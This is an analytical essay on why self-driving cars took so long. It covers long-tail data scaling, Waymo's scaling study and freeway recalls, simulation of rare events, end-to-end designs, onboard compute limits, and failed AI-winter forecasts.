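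| *β* | Data to halve the error, learning at first sight | Data to halve the error, with noise | Data for one more nine, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 times | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 64 times | 1 million times |
| 1.25 | 32 times | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

Even the perfect learner slows down, because it has to wait for each case to occur. Noise squares the amount of extra data required. If the bottom row described real driving, collecting more data would be a hopeless way to gain even one nine.

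### How well does the model fit real driving?

In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's model, the rare cases have nothing in common. A coin toss can set the right answer to each one, so learning a thousand of them doesn't help the network with the next, and it can only memorise them. Real situations overlap much more. A fallen motorcyclist looks a good deal like a fallen cyclist, and the right response to both is to stop.

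If 100 rare cases teach the same lesson, the lesson turns up 100 times as often as any one of them, and by the formula the network needs 10,000 times less data to learn it. A network that has already learnt about people and objects from millions of pictures may start with many such lessons. In *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), a companion post, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua themselves list pretrained models among the methods that improve the signal.

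Overlap can also mislead a network. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a person standing with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop and then go when the way is clear, but if the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. A pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign are all familiar, and only the combination is new. Koopman's team also found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or roadworks. So we can't assume that a network will learn nothing from similar cases, or that it will learn the right lesson.

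The derivation also has a technical gap. In the finished network that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct, the unit that handles a group of rare cases switches off whenever a common example arrives. An example can't adjust a unit that is switched off, so common examples would stop adding noise there. The noise calculation therefore applies only until the network develops such units, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not work out how long that takes.

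Their evidence that real systems learn this slowly comes from language models. They say that under "the Chinchilla law" error falls as *T*^(−*α*), with *α* below 0.1, and *β* = 1.25 gives *α* = 0.1 exactly. But in the Chinchilla paper, published by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, the exponent for the amount of data is about 0.28. Values below 0.1 come from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which did not subtract the part of the loss that no amount of data could remove.

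Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate that a hundredfold cut in error would take 10²⁰ times as much data. With the corrected exponent of 0.28, it would take about 14 million times as much, which is smaller by a factor of several trillion. In their model, that exponent corresponds to a *β* of about 2.3, so the evidence from language fits the second row of the table much better than the last. This evidence is only indirect for cars, because a language model's loss measures how well it predicts the next piece of text, and we shouldn't expect crashes to fall at the same rate.

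Companies seem to improve faster than even the second row implies. Karpathy estimates that Tesla gained two or three nines in five years. At *β* = 2, that would have taken between 100 million and a trillion times as much data, which no fleet could have collected. Either the tail is lighter than *β* = 2 implies, or Tesla's gains came largely from something other than more of the same data.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would probably choose the second explanation, and they have a commercial interest in it. Mobileye has developed an AI agent called Meteor as an alternative to simply collecting data. Meteor examines the driving system's failures and proposes a cause. In one example, it suggests that a detector misses pedestrians unless their head, torso and legs are all visible. It then searches millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes, such as feet hidden by a car bonnet, and generates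 artificial ones if it finds too few. If the detector does much worse on these scenes than on average, Meteor adds them to the training data.

This is a sensible response, since by their formula, making a case a thousand times more common in training cuts the data required a millionfold. But the post gives no failure rates from before and after Meteor was used, so it is hard to say how well it works. Meteor also needs a first failure to start from. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua believe that there are a huge number of rare situations but that someone with the right tools could list them. Koopman thinks the number is infinite for practical purposes.

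### Waymo's scaling study

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a driving model gains from more training. The Waymo researchers trained 84 networks, the largest about 130 times the size of the smallest, on up to 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. Each network received five seconds of traffic data and predicted how up to eight road users, including the Waymo car, would move over the next eleven seconds.

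The networks' prediction error fell steadily as the computing power used in training rose, roughly as a power law. Making the best use of ten times the computing power required a network about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. The best networks were about one-fiftieth the size of language models trained with the same computing power, so driving needs a lot of data for each adjustable number in the network. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most of the data show uneventful driving, such as going straight ahead.

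Good predictions don't guarantee good driving, because a small mistake can put the car in a position that no human driver in the data was ever in. So the researchers also let the networks drive in simulation for thirty seconds at a time. They counted a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures also fell as training increased. This is good evidence that driving still benefits from scale, though Waymo has an interest in that result because it has a large fleet.

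It is weaker evidence about very rare situations. The recordings cover 5.6 million miles, so a situation that arises once every 100 million miles had only about a 5% chance of appearing in them. The simulated test did use scenes chosen for being unusual, but presumably most of them were more like a busy junction than an aeroplane on the road.

The curves also appeared to be levelling off. A power law plus a constant fitted every measure better than a power law alone, which might mean that failures approach a floor above zero. Baniodeh and colleagues think the most likely causes are the limited data, the overlap between examples and the simplified scene descriptions given to the networks. The way they counted failures may also contribute. Two good drivers can make different progress through the same junction, so even an excellent network would sometimes count as failing because it was more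 patient than the driver it replaced. The researchers say their range of computing power, a little over a hundredfold, was too narrow to establish a law for driving failures.

They also looked for data that would cost less to collect. A network trained only on the other road users that Waymo's cars had observed could still predict the Waymo car's own motion, and ten observed miles were as useful as two or three miles of a safety driver's own driving. One car passes many others, so observed driving could add a lot of rare events to a company's data. But all the observations came from Waymo's own vehicles on the same streets, and recordings from elsewhere might be less useful.

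Their review of earlier work includes a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, who trained end-to-end systems on 30,000 hours of driving. Performance again followed a power law in the amount of data, and it improved significantly when they increased the share of long-tail scenes. This supports the practical half of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument, which is that the choice of data matters as well as the amount.

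### Simulating rare events

Engineers can make rare events as common as they like in a simulator. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in a million, and the self-driving car crashes in 1% of those cases. An ordinary simulation would then need about 100 million trips to produce a single crash. If the engineers instead program a dangerous cut-in into every second trip, the car crashes about once in 200 trips. Cut-ins are now 500,000 times as common as in reality, so the engineers divide the simulated crash rate by 500,000 to get the real rate of one in 100 million. They can estimate it this way after hundreds of simulated trips instead of 100 million.

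Near misses can speed up testing further. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) measures safety mainly by the shortest time to a collision during each simulated drive, and estimates how often that time falls below a threshold. This way, a drive that nearly ended in a crash also provides information.

This kind of reweighting tends to fail in complicated traffic. Liu and Feng explain that the estimates become so variable that many methods can handle only short scenes with few other vehicles. In 2023 Feng, Liu and colleagues published a way round this in *Nature*, called dense reinforcement learning. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves when these would test the car most, and had them learn only from those moments. Their tests ran between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary ones. If that speed-up applied to the 11 billion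 miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show a 20% reduction in deaths, the distance would fall to between 110,000 and 11 million miles.

In practice the saving is less certain, because the estimated crash rate depends on how well the engineers know real traffic. If dangerous cut-ins are ten times as common as they believe, the true crash rate from cut-ins is ten times their estimate. A simulator can also make cut-ins half a million times more common, but, as Koopman warned in 2018, it tests only what somebody has thought to put in it. Simulation therefore helps most with known dangers that rarely occur on the road, and would leave most of Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise undiscovered.

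### Asking for help, and three failures

A driverless car doesn't have to master every rare situation if it can recognise that it is in one, stop safely and request help. After 100 million miles, the imaginary car with three groups of faults still failed 99 times per million miles. If it recognised 95% of those situations in time and stopped, its dangerous failures would drop to about five per million miles, a gain of 1.3 nines without training on any of those situations. This is probably part of why Waymo could start a driverless service long before its cars had encountered every rare situation. Koopman considers remote staff essential for the same reason. But he adds that learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so a car may not detect that it needs help.

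Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that a company can know about a failure, train against it and still not fix it. Cars have to stop for a bus that is letting children on or off, and Waymo's cars sometimes failed to. Tech Brew (2026) reports that situations like this are too common to count as edge cases. A school district tried to help Waymo train its cars to stop, but according to a March 2026 article in *Wired* that Koopman cites, the effort didn't work.

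Koopman defines an edge case as anything that the training data under-represents, and says that a car that makes a mistake has by definition met one, unless its equipment is defective. That definition isn't much help here, because the cars had already received more examples of school buses. He also speculates that end-to-end systems learn sophisticated behaviour easily but that bad habits are hard to train out of them. If so, engineers can't count on fixing each fault the first time they see it, and the table at the start of this section is too optimistic.

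In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could cross a junction with dead lights, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm what to do. One dead light is a minor problem, but so many cars asked for help at once that the staff fell behind, and cars blocked the streets. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman points out that if 98% of cars handle such an event correctly, a fleet of 1,000 still has 20 in trouble at once. All the calculations above treat failures as independent, which is reasonable for fallen motorcyclists but not for power cuts or earthquakes. The average rate of requests for help is therefore a poor guide to how many staff a company needs on such a day.

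The failures on freeways had the largest consequences. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) counts at least 13 such incidents. Waymo then paused freeway driving and, during the pause, recalled 3,871 cars for a software update, as eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports.

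In November three Waymo cars drove into the same active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The California Department of Motor Vehicles justified its ban on Waymo's freeway driving by citing "recurring incursions" that had continued after the earlier fixes (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo said that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101 (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

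Roadworks and freeways are both common, and the recordings that Baniodeh and colleagues used in 2025 included construction zones, road closures and freeway driving. The cars may have lacked enough examples of the combination, a closed ramp or lane approached at freeway speed. Koopman gives a similar example, in which a stop sign is familiar but a person holding one is not. Whatever the cause, the cars evidently didn't recognise that they needed help. Three of them also made the same mistake in the same place. Three human drivers might have done so too, but the cars were all running the same software.

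The ban had a second cause that fits the usual idea of the long tail much better. Highway patrol officers sometimes slow traffic by driving across the lanes in front of it, and on Highway 280 a Waymo appeared to try to pass officers who were doing this. Few drivers see this often, but most would guess they should stay behind the police.

Waymo issued another recall in November (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). California will lift its ban only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. That may be hard to show by driving, because after the first fix Waymo's cars were back on freeways for about three months before they entered the closure on Route 101. Another three months without an incident would therefore be weak evidence that the second fix had worked.

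## Was the delay a failure of deep learning or of something else?

Rare situations are hard for anything that learns from examples, so the delay they caused counts against deep learning itself. But self-driving cars also had handicaps that many other AI systems don't have. People wrote much of the driving logic by hand, the networks had to run on a small computer in the car, and companies needed permits, vehicles and a lot of money. The more of the delay these handicaps explain, the weaker the delay is as evidence about AI that runs in a data centre.

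### Handwritten planning

People who expect AGI soon are often asked why self-driving cars have taken so long. One answer, from about 2023, is that Tesla's cameras had a resolution of only 1.2 megapixels, so its networks were in effect driving with bad eyesight, while Waymo's lidar made the job easier than it is for a person. If that is right, Tesla's trouble had little to do with its networks.

Another answer is that the cars used the wrong kind of AI. The systems that seemed to be approaching AGI were single networks trained on huge amounts of data, whereas a driving system was a set of special-purpose modules joined by handwritten rules. The person who proposed this thought companies had kept the old design partly out of habit and partly because they were afraid to trust one network with people's lives. The same person had also bet that cars would match human drivers when companies moved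 towards end-to-end training.

Relying on cameras alone can't explain why Waymo was late, since Waymo had lidar all along. Sensors may explain part of Tesla's longer delay. Axios reports that Waymo found visibility far better when cameras, lidar and radar worked together. But Tesla began fitting better cameras in 2023 and still needed a monitor in every robotaxi until January 2026.

We can test the argument about design by looking at when each company switched and what happened next. Wayve, a British start-up founded in 2017, rejected the usual approach from early on and trained a single network for the whole task instead. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, describes the usual approach in Understanding AI as splitting driving into components and largely engineering them by hand.

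Tesla kept its modules longer because they were easier to debug. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, says the company eventually found that "codifying human values was really difficult". The release notes for version 12 of its software, which Torque News reproduces, describe a single network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. When Musk demonstrated this version, he pointed out that it contained no code about roundabouts. During the same drive, according to InsideEVs, the car slowed for a stop sign without fully stopping, and Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of people do stop. A programmer could have required a full stop with one rule, but a network trained to imitate people can also learn to roll through stop signs.

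Waymo moved more gradually. In 2024 it published EMMA, a research model built on Google's Gemini that turned camera images directly into a planned path. EMMA handled complicated scenes well but was poor at judging where things were, and it needed too much computing power for a car. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes Waymo's current system, which has three main parts. A fast network combines the sensor data and locates objects, and a slower one, trained with Gemini, interprets strange scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane beside it may be clear, but the slower network can signal that the car should turn round. A third network uses the output of both to predict the traffic and plan a path.

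Training adjusts all three networks to reduce errors in the planned path. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov therefore argues that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, and that such a system can still have modules. In that sense Waymo has switched to end-to-end too, although it still checks each path separately.

### Did the new designs speed things up?

Tesla offers the clearest before-and-after comparison, but the data are poor. *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* (Hetzner, 2025) examines figures that Tesla owners submitted to a public website. Owners reported 724 motorway miles between critical interventions with software from late 2024, up from 85 with versions released over the previous half-year. Tesla moved motorway driving to the new network between the earliest and latest of those versions, so the switch may account for some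 of the gain.

City driving had switched to the new design months earlier, and its distance rose only from 21 miles to 40, a gain of about 0.28 nines in roughly half a year. Karpathy recalled a gain of two or three nines in five years, when Tesla still relied heavily on handwritten code, which is about the same rate. The new design may have let Tesla keep improving after the old one could improve no further, but these figures don't show Tesla improving faster.

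We shouldn't rely much on the website's figures, because its volunteers choose what to report. *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* examines a later twentyfold jump on the same site that appeared with version 14.1 and almost disappeared with version 14.2. Tesla's *Article 39* reports 40 to 69% fewer major collisions for Teslas using its supervised software than for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, but this difference reflects the person at the wheel as well as the network.

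The Austin robotaxis are a better test, although a small one. They had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026). A safety monitor was in the car for nearly all of those miles. Waymo's cars in California, with nobody in the front seats, had about one collision of any kind every 167,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026. The cities and reporting rules differ, but there is no sign here that the company with the more purely end-to-end approach had become more reliable.

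Tesla started driverless rides two years after the switch, having failed to do so in the seven years before it. This is the best evidence that the design mattered. But the service is still small. Waymo drives a million miles every two days. Tesla reached its first million unsupervised miles in early September, about eight months after it began removing the monitors, according to Dow (2026), *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*.

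Waymo's expansion in 2026 also fits the idea that large learned models make it easier to expand to new cities. But Waymo raised a lot of money that February, and it hasn't said exactly when its fleet switched to the new design, so we can't tell how much of the expansion came from the software and how much from the money. Its cars already crashed less often than human drivers between 2021 and 2024, when the switch was probably incomplete. The bet that cars would need the new design to match human drivers therefore looks wrong, at least for ordinary crashes on city streets.

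Wayve is the hardest case for the argument because it had the supposedly right design from the start, yet in December 2025 it was still preparing to bring its system to market. One explanation is that the design was right but the technology it needed wasn't ready. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, dates only from 2017, and large models that understand both images and text came later. Nvidia's 2016 end-to-end network could steer only on fairly simple roads.

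If that explanation is correct, the design argument is a weaker defense of deep learning than it seems. Engineers in 2016 wrote rules largely because their networks couldn't plan well enough, which is a failure of the deep learning of the time. The delay is still only weak evidence about the much larger networks that came later. Some of the old parts may also not have been mistakes. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard at its scale, although he has a commercial reason to think so.

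### A computer that fits in a car

A self-driving car can't spend a minute on a hard question, as a chatbot can. At 30 miles an hour it travels about 13 metres in a second, so if its network takes a second to detect a child stepping out, the car has already covered much of the distance it had to stop in. Waymo considers models that reason in language too slow to control the car, so it uses one only to advise the faster network.

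Power is another limit. A reader of Christiano's post about his lost bets estimated how much it matters for a Tesla, starting from a driving chip that uses 36 watts and a battery that holds 55 kilowatt-hours and lasts ten hours at about 30 miles an hour. Over those ten hours the chip uses 0.36 kilowatt-hours, or about 0.7% of the battery. The whole car draws 5.5 kilowatts on average, so a larger computer shortens the range by

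share of range lost = extra power / (5.5 kW + extra power)

| Computing power | Chip's draw | Range lost |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 36 watts | – |
| Ten times as much | 360 watts | 6% |
| A hundred times as much | 3.6 kilowatts | 39% |

Tesla's computer has two of these chips, which would roughly double the middle figure. The motor uses several times as much power at motorway speeds, so the computer's share would be smaller. A tenfold increase in computing therefore looks practical, and the reader wondered whether Tesla was making a mistake by not trying it. A hundredfold increase would use too much power to be practical unless chips became more efficient.

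Cost may be the tighter limit. The reader guessed that a chip might cost $5,000, so ten times the computing power would add $45,000 to the price of the car. Few private buyers would pay that. For a robotaxi that lasts 300,000 miles, it would add 15 cents a mile, or about $1.20 a ride at the roughly eight miles Waymo's cars now drive per ride. A taxi company could probably afford that, so cost limits Tesla's original plan, in which ordinary owners' cars would drive themselves, much more than it limits Waymo's.

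In April 2026 Musk admitted that about 4 million Teslas could not meet that plan. These cars have a computer called Hardware 3, which Tesla installed from 2019 to early 2023. Quartz (2026) reports that he blamed the computer's memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read from its memory), which is an eighth of the newer computer's. According to Electrek (2026), an upgrade requires new cameras as well as a new computer.

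Bandwidth matters because a chip has to read a network's adjustable numbers from memory each time it runs the network. If it runs twenty times a second and each number takes up one byte, the largest possible network has as many numbers as the chip can read bytes in a twentieth of a second. IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026) gives the bandwidths in this table:

| Computer | Bytes per second | Largest network |
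|---|---|---|
| Hardware 3, as Tesla announced it | 68 billion | 3.4 billion numbers |
| Hardware 3, as Musk now describes it | 28 billion | 1.4 billion numbers |
| The newer computer, AI4 | 224 billion | 11.2 billion numbers |

The first two rows differ because of a problem that Musk likened to a hardware defect at a shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026. Tesla had planned for a threefold gap between the two computers but got an eightfold one, which he attributed to another company's design inside the chip. That is bad luck for Tesla's customers and has no bearing on AGI. But cars with the newer computer also needed supervision until 2026, so this problem can't have been the main cause of the delay.

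Even the newer computer can only run networks hundreds of times smaller than today's largest language models, which have roughly 5 trillion parameters. Companies get round this partly by distillation, which means training a large network and then training a small one to copy its answers. Waymo does this because its best models are too big for the car. Tesla planned a distilled version of its newer software for Hardware 3.

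It is hard to say how much the size limit delayed anyone. The best driving networks in the study by Baniodeh and colleagues were only about one-fiftieth the size of comparable language models, so a car may not need anything as big. By the same ratio, though, a driving network trained like the largest language models would have about 100 billion parameters, nine times as many as Tesla's newer computer can hold. EMMA still judged positions badly even though its designers could ignore the limits of a car's computer, which is evidence against blaming the size limit. Tesla also seems unconcerned about memory, since it cut the amount in its next two chips to make more of them for its robots. According to IBTimes UK's *Tesla Cut AI Chip Memory Specs for Optimus* (2026), Musk expects the cut to have almost no effect on performance.

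### How much practice does a driver need?

Teenagers learn to drive in about twenty hours. Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that, even counting their first sixteen years as training, they need a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo or Tesla did. If he is right, self-driving cars exposed a weakness in deep learning that would affect almost any skill.

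The comparison depends heavily on what we count. Sixteen years contain about 90,000 waking hours. The table compares that with several measures of Waymo's experience, assuming an average of 25 miles an hour:

| What counts as Waymo's data | Hours | Compared with a teenager's life |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings in its 2025 scaling study | 447,000 | 5 times |
| All its driverless miles to June 2026 | 11 million | 120 times |
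| 20 billion simulated miles | 800 million | 9,000 times |

Only the last row reaches Patel's range. Waymo simulates tens of billions of miles, but this takes computing time and hardly any human driving. The recordings in the scaling study amount to about 22,000 times the teenager's twenty hours of practice, so something close to Patel's figure applies if we leave out the sixteen years. Tesla's total could be much higher, because millions of owners' cars could supply data. But "millions of video clips" may not be much footage. Ten million half-minute clips would last 83,000 hours, slightly less than the teenager's waking life.

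The usual reply to claims like Patel's is that people who learn to drive in twenty hours don't start from nothing. A teenager already knows that a child may follow a ball into the road and that lorries can't stop quickly. Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much such knowledge helps in a simple video game. When they disguised the objects so that players couldn't recognise them, the time people needed to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty.

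Patel allows for this and still sees a gap between people and models. He points out that large models need masses of expert examples for each new skill even after training on most of the internet, while an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers. For driving, the fairest test would be to give a general learning program eighteen years of video, books and games, followed by thirty hours in a car. No one has produced a good driver that way. The record of self-driving cars doesn't show whether no known method could do it or whether the resulting network would be too big for a car.

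A larger network would help somewhat, since it learns more from the same examples. Patel uses the Chinchilla study of language models to estimate how much. In that study, the loss of a network with *N* adjustable numbers and *D* units of data is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

where *E*, *A* and *B* are constants. If a company has divided its computing power well between size and data, the second term is about 0.82 times the third. An infinitely large network would remove the second term completely, so the third could grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the loss. That needs 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel puts it at about ten. If driving followed the same formula, even an unlimited onboard computer couldn't close a gap of a thousand.

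In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a driving network by self-play, in which copies of the same network control all the road users in a simulation. Each copy gained a point for reaching its destination and lost one for crashing or leaving the road. Networks trained this way learn to avoid one another but can develop habits that people would find strange, such as squeezing through tiny gaps. So the researchers first trained a small network to imitate thirty minutes of human driving, then penalised the self-play network whenever its choices differed too much from the imitator's.

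The network learned from half an hour of human driving data and practised through self-play for the equivalent of 63 years, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics chip. In scenes with recorded human traffic, it caused a collision 0.7% of the time. The rate was 2.1% for self-play without any human data, and 1.6% for a network that mainly imitated people and learned from 52 days of recordings. The human data also made crashes milder. The share of network-caused collisions with a change in speed above 15 miles an hour fell from 23% to 2%.

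This is good evidence that a network can learn to interact with traffic from very little human driving, but it is far from learning to drive in half an hour. The network received the exact positions of nearby objects, so it never had to recognise anything in a camera image. The starting positions and destinations came from Waymo's large dataset. Each scene lasts only nine seconds, so a collision in 0.7% of scenes means about one for every twenty minutes of driving, although many of the scenes are busier than an average trip. The rate was 2.1 to 2.8% in a set of especially difficult scenes, and nobody knows how well these results would transfer to real roads.

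Self-play also works poorly for rules that exist for other people's benefit. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained networks on the map of a real city. The networks exploited loopholes in the scoring at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. Engineers can add a reward for stopping, but that means writing rules by hand again.

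Deep learning might still make it cheaper to expand to new cities. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes adapting a neural network to a new city through self-play on the city's map, without recordings of people driving there.

Self-driving companies lacked examples of rare situations, which ordinary commuting seldom provides. If a shortage of ordinary driving data had caused the delay, Tesla should have finished first, because it had by far the largest fleet, but Waymo beat it by more than five years.

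### Permits, money and the pandemic

Driverless cars also needed legal permission, but getting it doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Arizona let Waymo run cars without a human driver in 2017, yet the company took three more years to open its driverless service to the public there.

Tesla's recent record is similar. Lambert (2026) explains in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Tesla still needs a driver in every car in California because it doesn't want to give the state the data that a driverless permit requires. That requirement doesn't apply in Texas and Florida, yet Tesla's driverless cars there largely avoid highways and the harder parts of town. California's law explains why Tesla has no driverless service in San Francisco, but the limits in Texas and Florida suggest that its software isn't ready for every kind of driving.

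Liability slows deployment less directly, by raising the standard the cars have to meet. When a person supervises the software, much of the blame for a crash falls on that person. In a driverless car it falls on the company, and Cruise lost its California permits after a single terrible accident. A sensible company will therefore want its cars to be much safer than human drivers before it expands. If reliability improves by half a nine a year, going from human reliability to ten times better takes two years. Law and public opinion cause this delay, but in the record it would look like slow engineering.

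Tesla is similarly cautious about customers' cars. In October 2026 it set a target of letting them drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027. At first, this would apply only to cars that owners add to the fleet Tesla manages, and only within its existing service areas.

The pandemic also caused some delay. Waymo suspended its Phoenix service in March 2020 and reopened it that October. Christiano thought the pandemic had been a major setback for ride-hailing in general, and it probably encouraged Uber and Lyft to sell their self-driving units. Public opposition was a smaller obstacle. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco stopped cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The state regulator postponed its vote on paid rides but approved them that August.

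A lack of money is harder to judge as an explanation because it was both a cause and an effect of the delay. The backers of Argo AI and Cruise stopped funding them partly because the cars were late. More money earlier might not have helped much, since Cruise failed despite GM's billions. A shortage of vehicles doesn't explain the delay in the early years either, because Waymo never took most of the vehicles it had agreements for.

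Detailed maps also slow expansion, but only a little. Waymo uses them to speed up testing in a new city and treats them as another input alongside its sensors. Waymo says preparing a city can take only a few months, so maps help explain why the service spreads city by city, but not why it started years later than people had hoped.

### Which causes apply to other AI systems?

Technology seems to have caused most of Waymo's delay in reaching a first big city. Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco about three and a half years after the end of 2020. Subtracting seven months for its pandemic closure and a full year for Californian permits and opposition still leaves nearly two years. The technical share is probably larger than this rough estimate, because Waymo was still improving its software while it waited. Money, permits and local preparation matter more to the time it has taken to reach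 the other cities.

Some of the causes of the technical delay don't apply to AI in general. A language model in a data centre can be far larger than any model in a car, and its users will usually wait a few seconds for an answer. Its makers also never had to replace hundreds of thousands of lines of handwritten rules. A household robot would share more of the car's problems, since it would have to react quickly and either carry its own computer or depend on a connection.

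Of the reasons self-driving cars were slow to arrive, the need for data applies best to AI in general. Patel thinks it hardly matters for common office tasks, because a company can pay for an enormous amount of training once and spread the cost over billions of uses. He expects more trouble in jobs that regularly involve unfamiliar problems, such as software engineering. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in mid-2026, when he was writing.

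## Did the stall foretell a slowdown in the rest of deep learning?

If a need for data held back self-driving cars, it might hold back other deep learning products too. Several critics made forecasts of this kind between 2018 and 2023, while the cars were behind schedule, and enough has happened since to check them.

### Forecasts of an AI winter

An AI winter is a period when disappointment with AI makes research money scarce. The fear that self-driving vehicles might cause one is older than deep learning. In the 1980s, the AI researcher Drew McDermott imagined such vehicles failing and causing a backlash in which nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Melanie Mitchell recalls his warning in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) and notes that a winter began about five years after he gave it. She sees the missed dates of 2020 as part of the same cycle, including *Business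 Insider*'s prediction of ten million self-driving cars by that year.

In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) warned that if driverless cars proved unsafe at scale, or never became fully autonomous after so many promises, "the whole field of AI could be in for a sharp downturn". He had a technical reason to expect disappointment. In 1997 he had trained small networks to copy even numbers, written in binary, from input to output. The networks could copy some even numbers they hadn't seen in training, but they failed on every odd one, answering 14, for example, when given 15. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so nothing in training had taught them to produce a 1 there. Marcus believed that the much larger networks of 2018 had the same weakness and could fill in gaps between familiar examples but not go beyond them. He wanted to keep deep learning and combine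 it with other tools.

In *AI winter is well on its way* (2018), Filip Piekniewski, another AI researcher, predicted an AI winter unconditionally. He considered self-driving cars by far the biggest blow to deep learning's reputation, and pointed to Nvidia's test car, which could not go ten miles without a disengagement, Tesla's missed coast-to-coast drive, and the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg. He also argued that deep learning did not scale. AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 started the boom, had about 60 million adjustable numbers, and he doubted that a network a thousand times larger would be qualitatively better. He offered much weaker evidence too, such as a drop in the deep learning researcher Andrew Ng's tweets from 0.8 a day in 2016 to 0.26 in early 2018.

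Piekniewski compared his forecast of an AI winter to predicting a stock market crash, which is almost certain to come but impossible to date. That makes the forecast hard to score, although he added that the winter might come "sooner rather than later". In *AI winter*, a review of the forecast five months later, Piekniewski (2018) quoted a source at GM who said nothing was on schedule with the company's robotaxis. He also listed the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* among the problems AI had not solved, but three days later he added a note that OpenAI had apparently solved it.

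### Winter came only for the cars

Piekniewski was right about the cars. GM missed its 2019 date, and by October 2022 Oreskovic (2022), in *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars*, described a once red-hot industry that seemed to have lost its way. Argo AI shut down that month. At about the same time, *Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022) asked whether AI as a whole faced a new winter. It cited self-driving cars as a reason to think that learning from data in changing surroundings might need a new scientific approach.

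OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and investment in AI rose enormously. The cars had disappointed people about as badly as Marcus feared, but the general downturn did not follow. One likely reason, which Marcus himself had mentioned, is that AI had far more practical uses than in the 1970s. Companies were already making money from deep learning in search, translation and advertising, so one late product gave them no reason to stop funding it.

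Piekniewski's claim about scale also failed. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers, almost 3,000 times as many as AlexNet, and could write short essays and simple programs. The comparison is a little unfair, because AlexNet only classified images, and he was right that networks like it had stopped improving much on that task. His more important mistake was about data. He thought that larger networks would need at least ten times as many examples, which in practice only simulated games could supply. The internet supplied enough examples for language, but nobody had a comparable collection of unusual driving situations, such as fallen ladders and closed motorway ramps.

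The contrast between driving and other AI abilities became extreme in November 2026. Waymo was still opening a few cities at a time, and on 11 November California banned it from the state's freeways because its cars kept driving into roadworks. Nine days later the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and announced the next day that all the steps were valid.

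So AI did not have to learn to drive before it could gain other abilities. Someone who used self-driving cars to predict progress in language, software or mathematics would have badly underestimated it.

Marcus's technical criticism holds up better than the forecast he drew from it. A proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years is hard to describe as filling in a gap between familiar examples. But Alpöge relied on Lean, a proof checker that follows strict rules and is not a neural network, which is fairly close to the mixture of tools Marcus recommended. A checker also makes a wrong attempt harmless, whereas Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car can't "hit refresh" afterwards.

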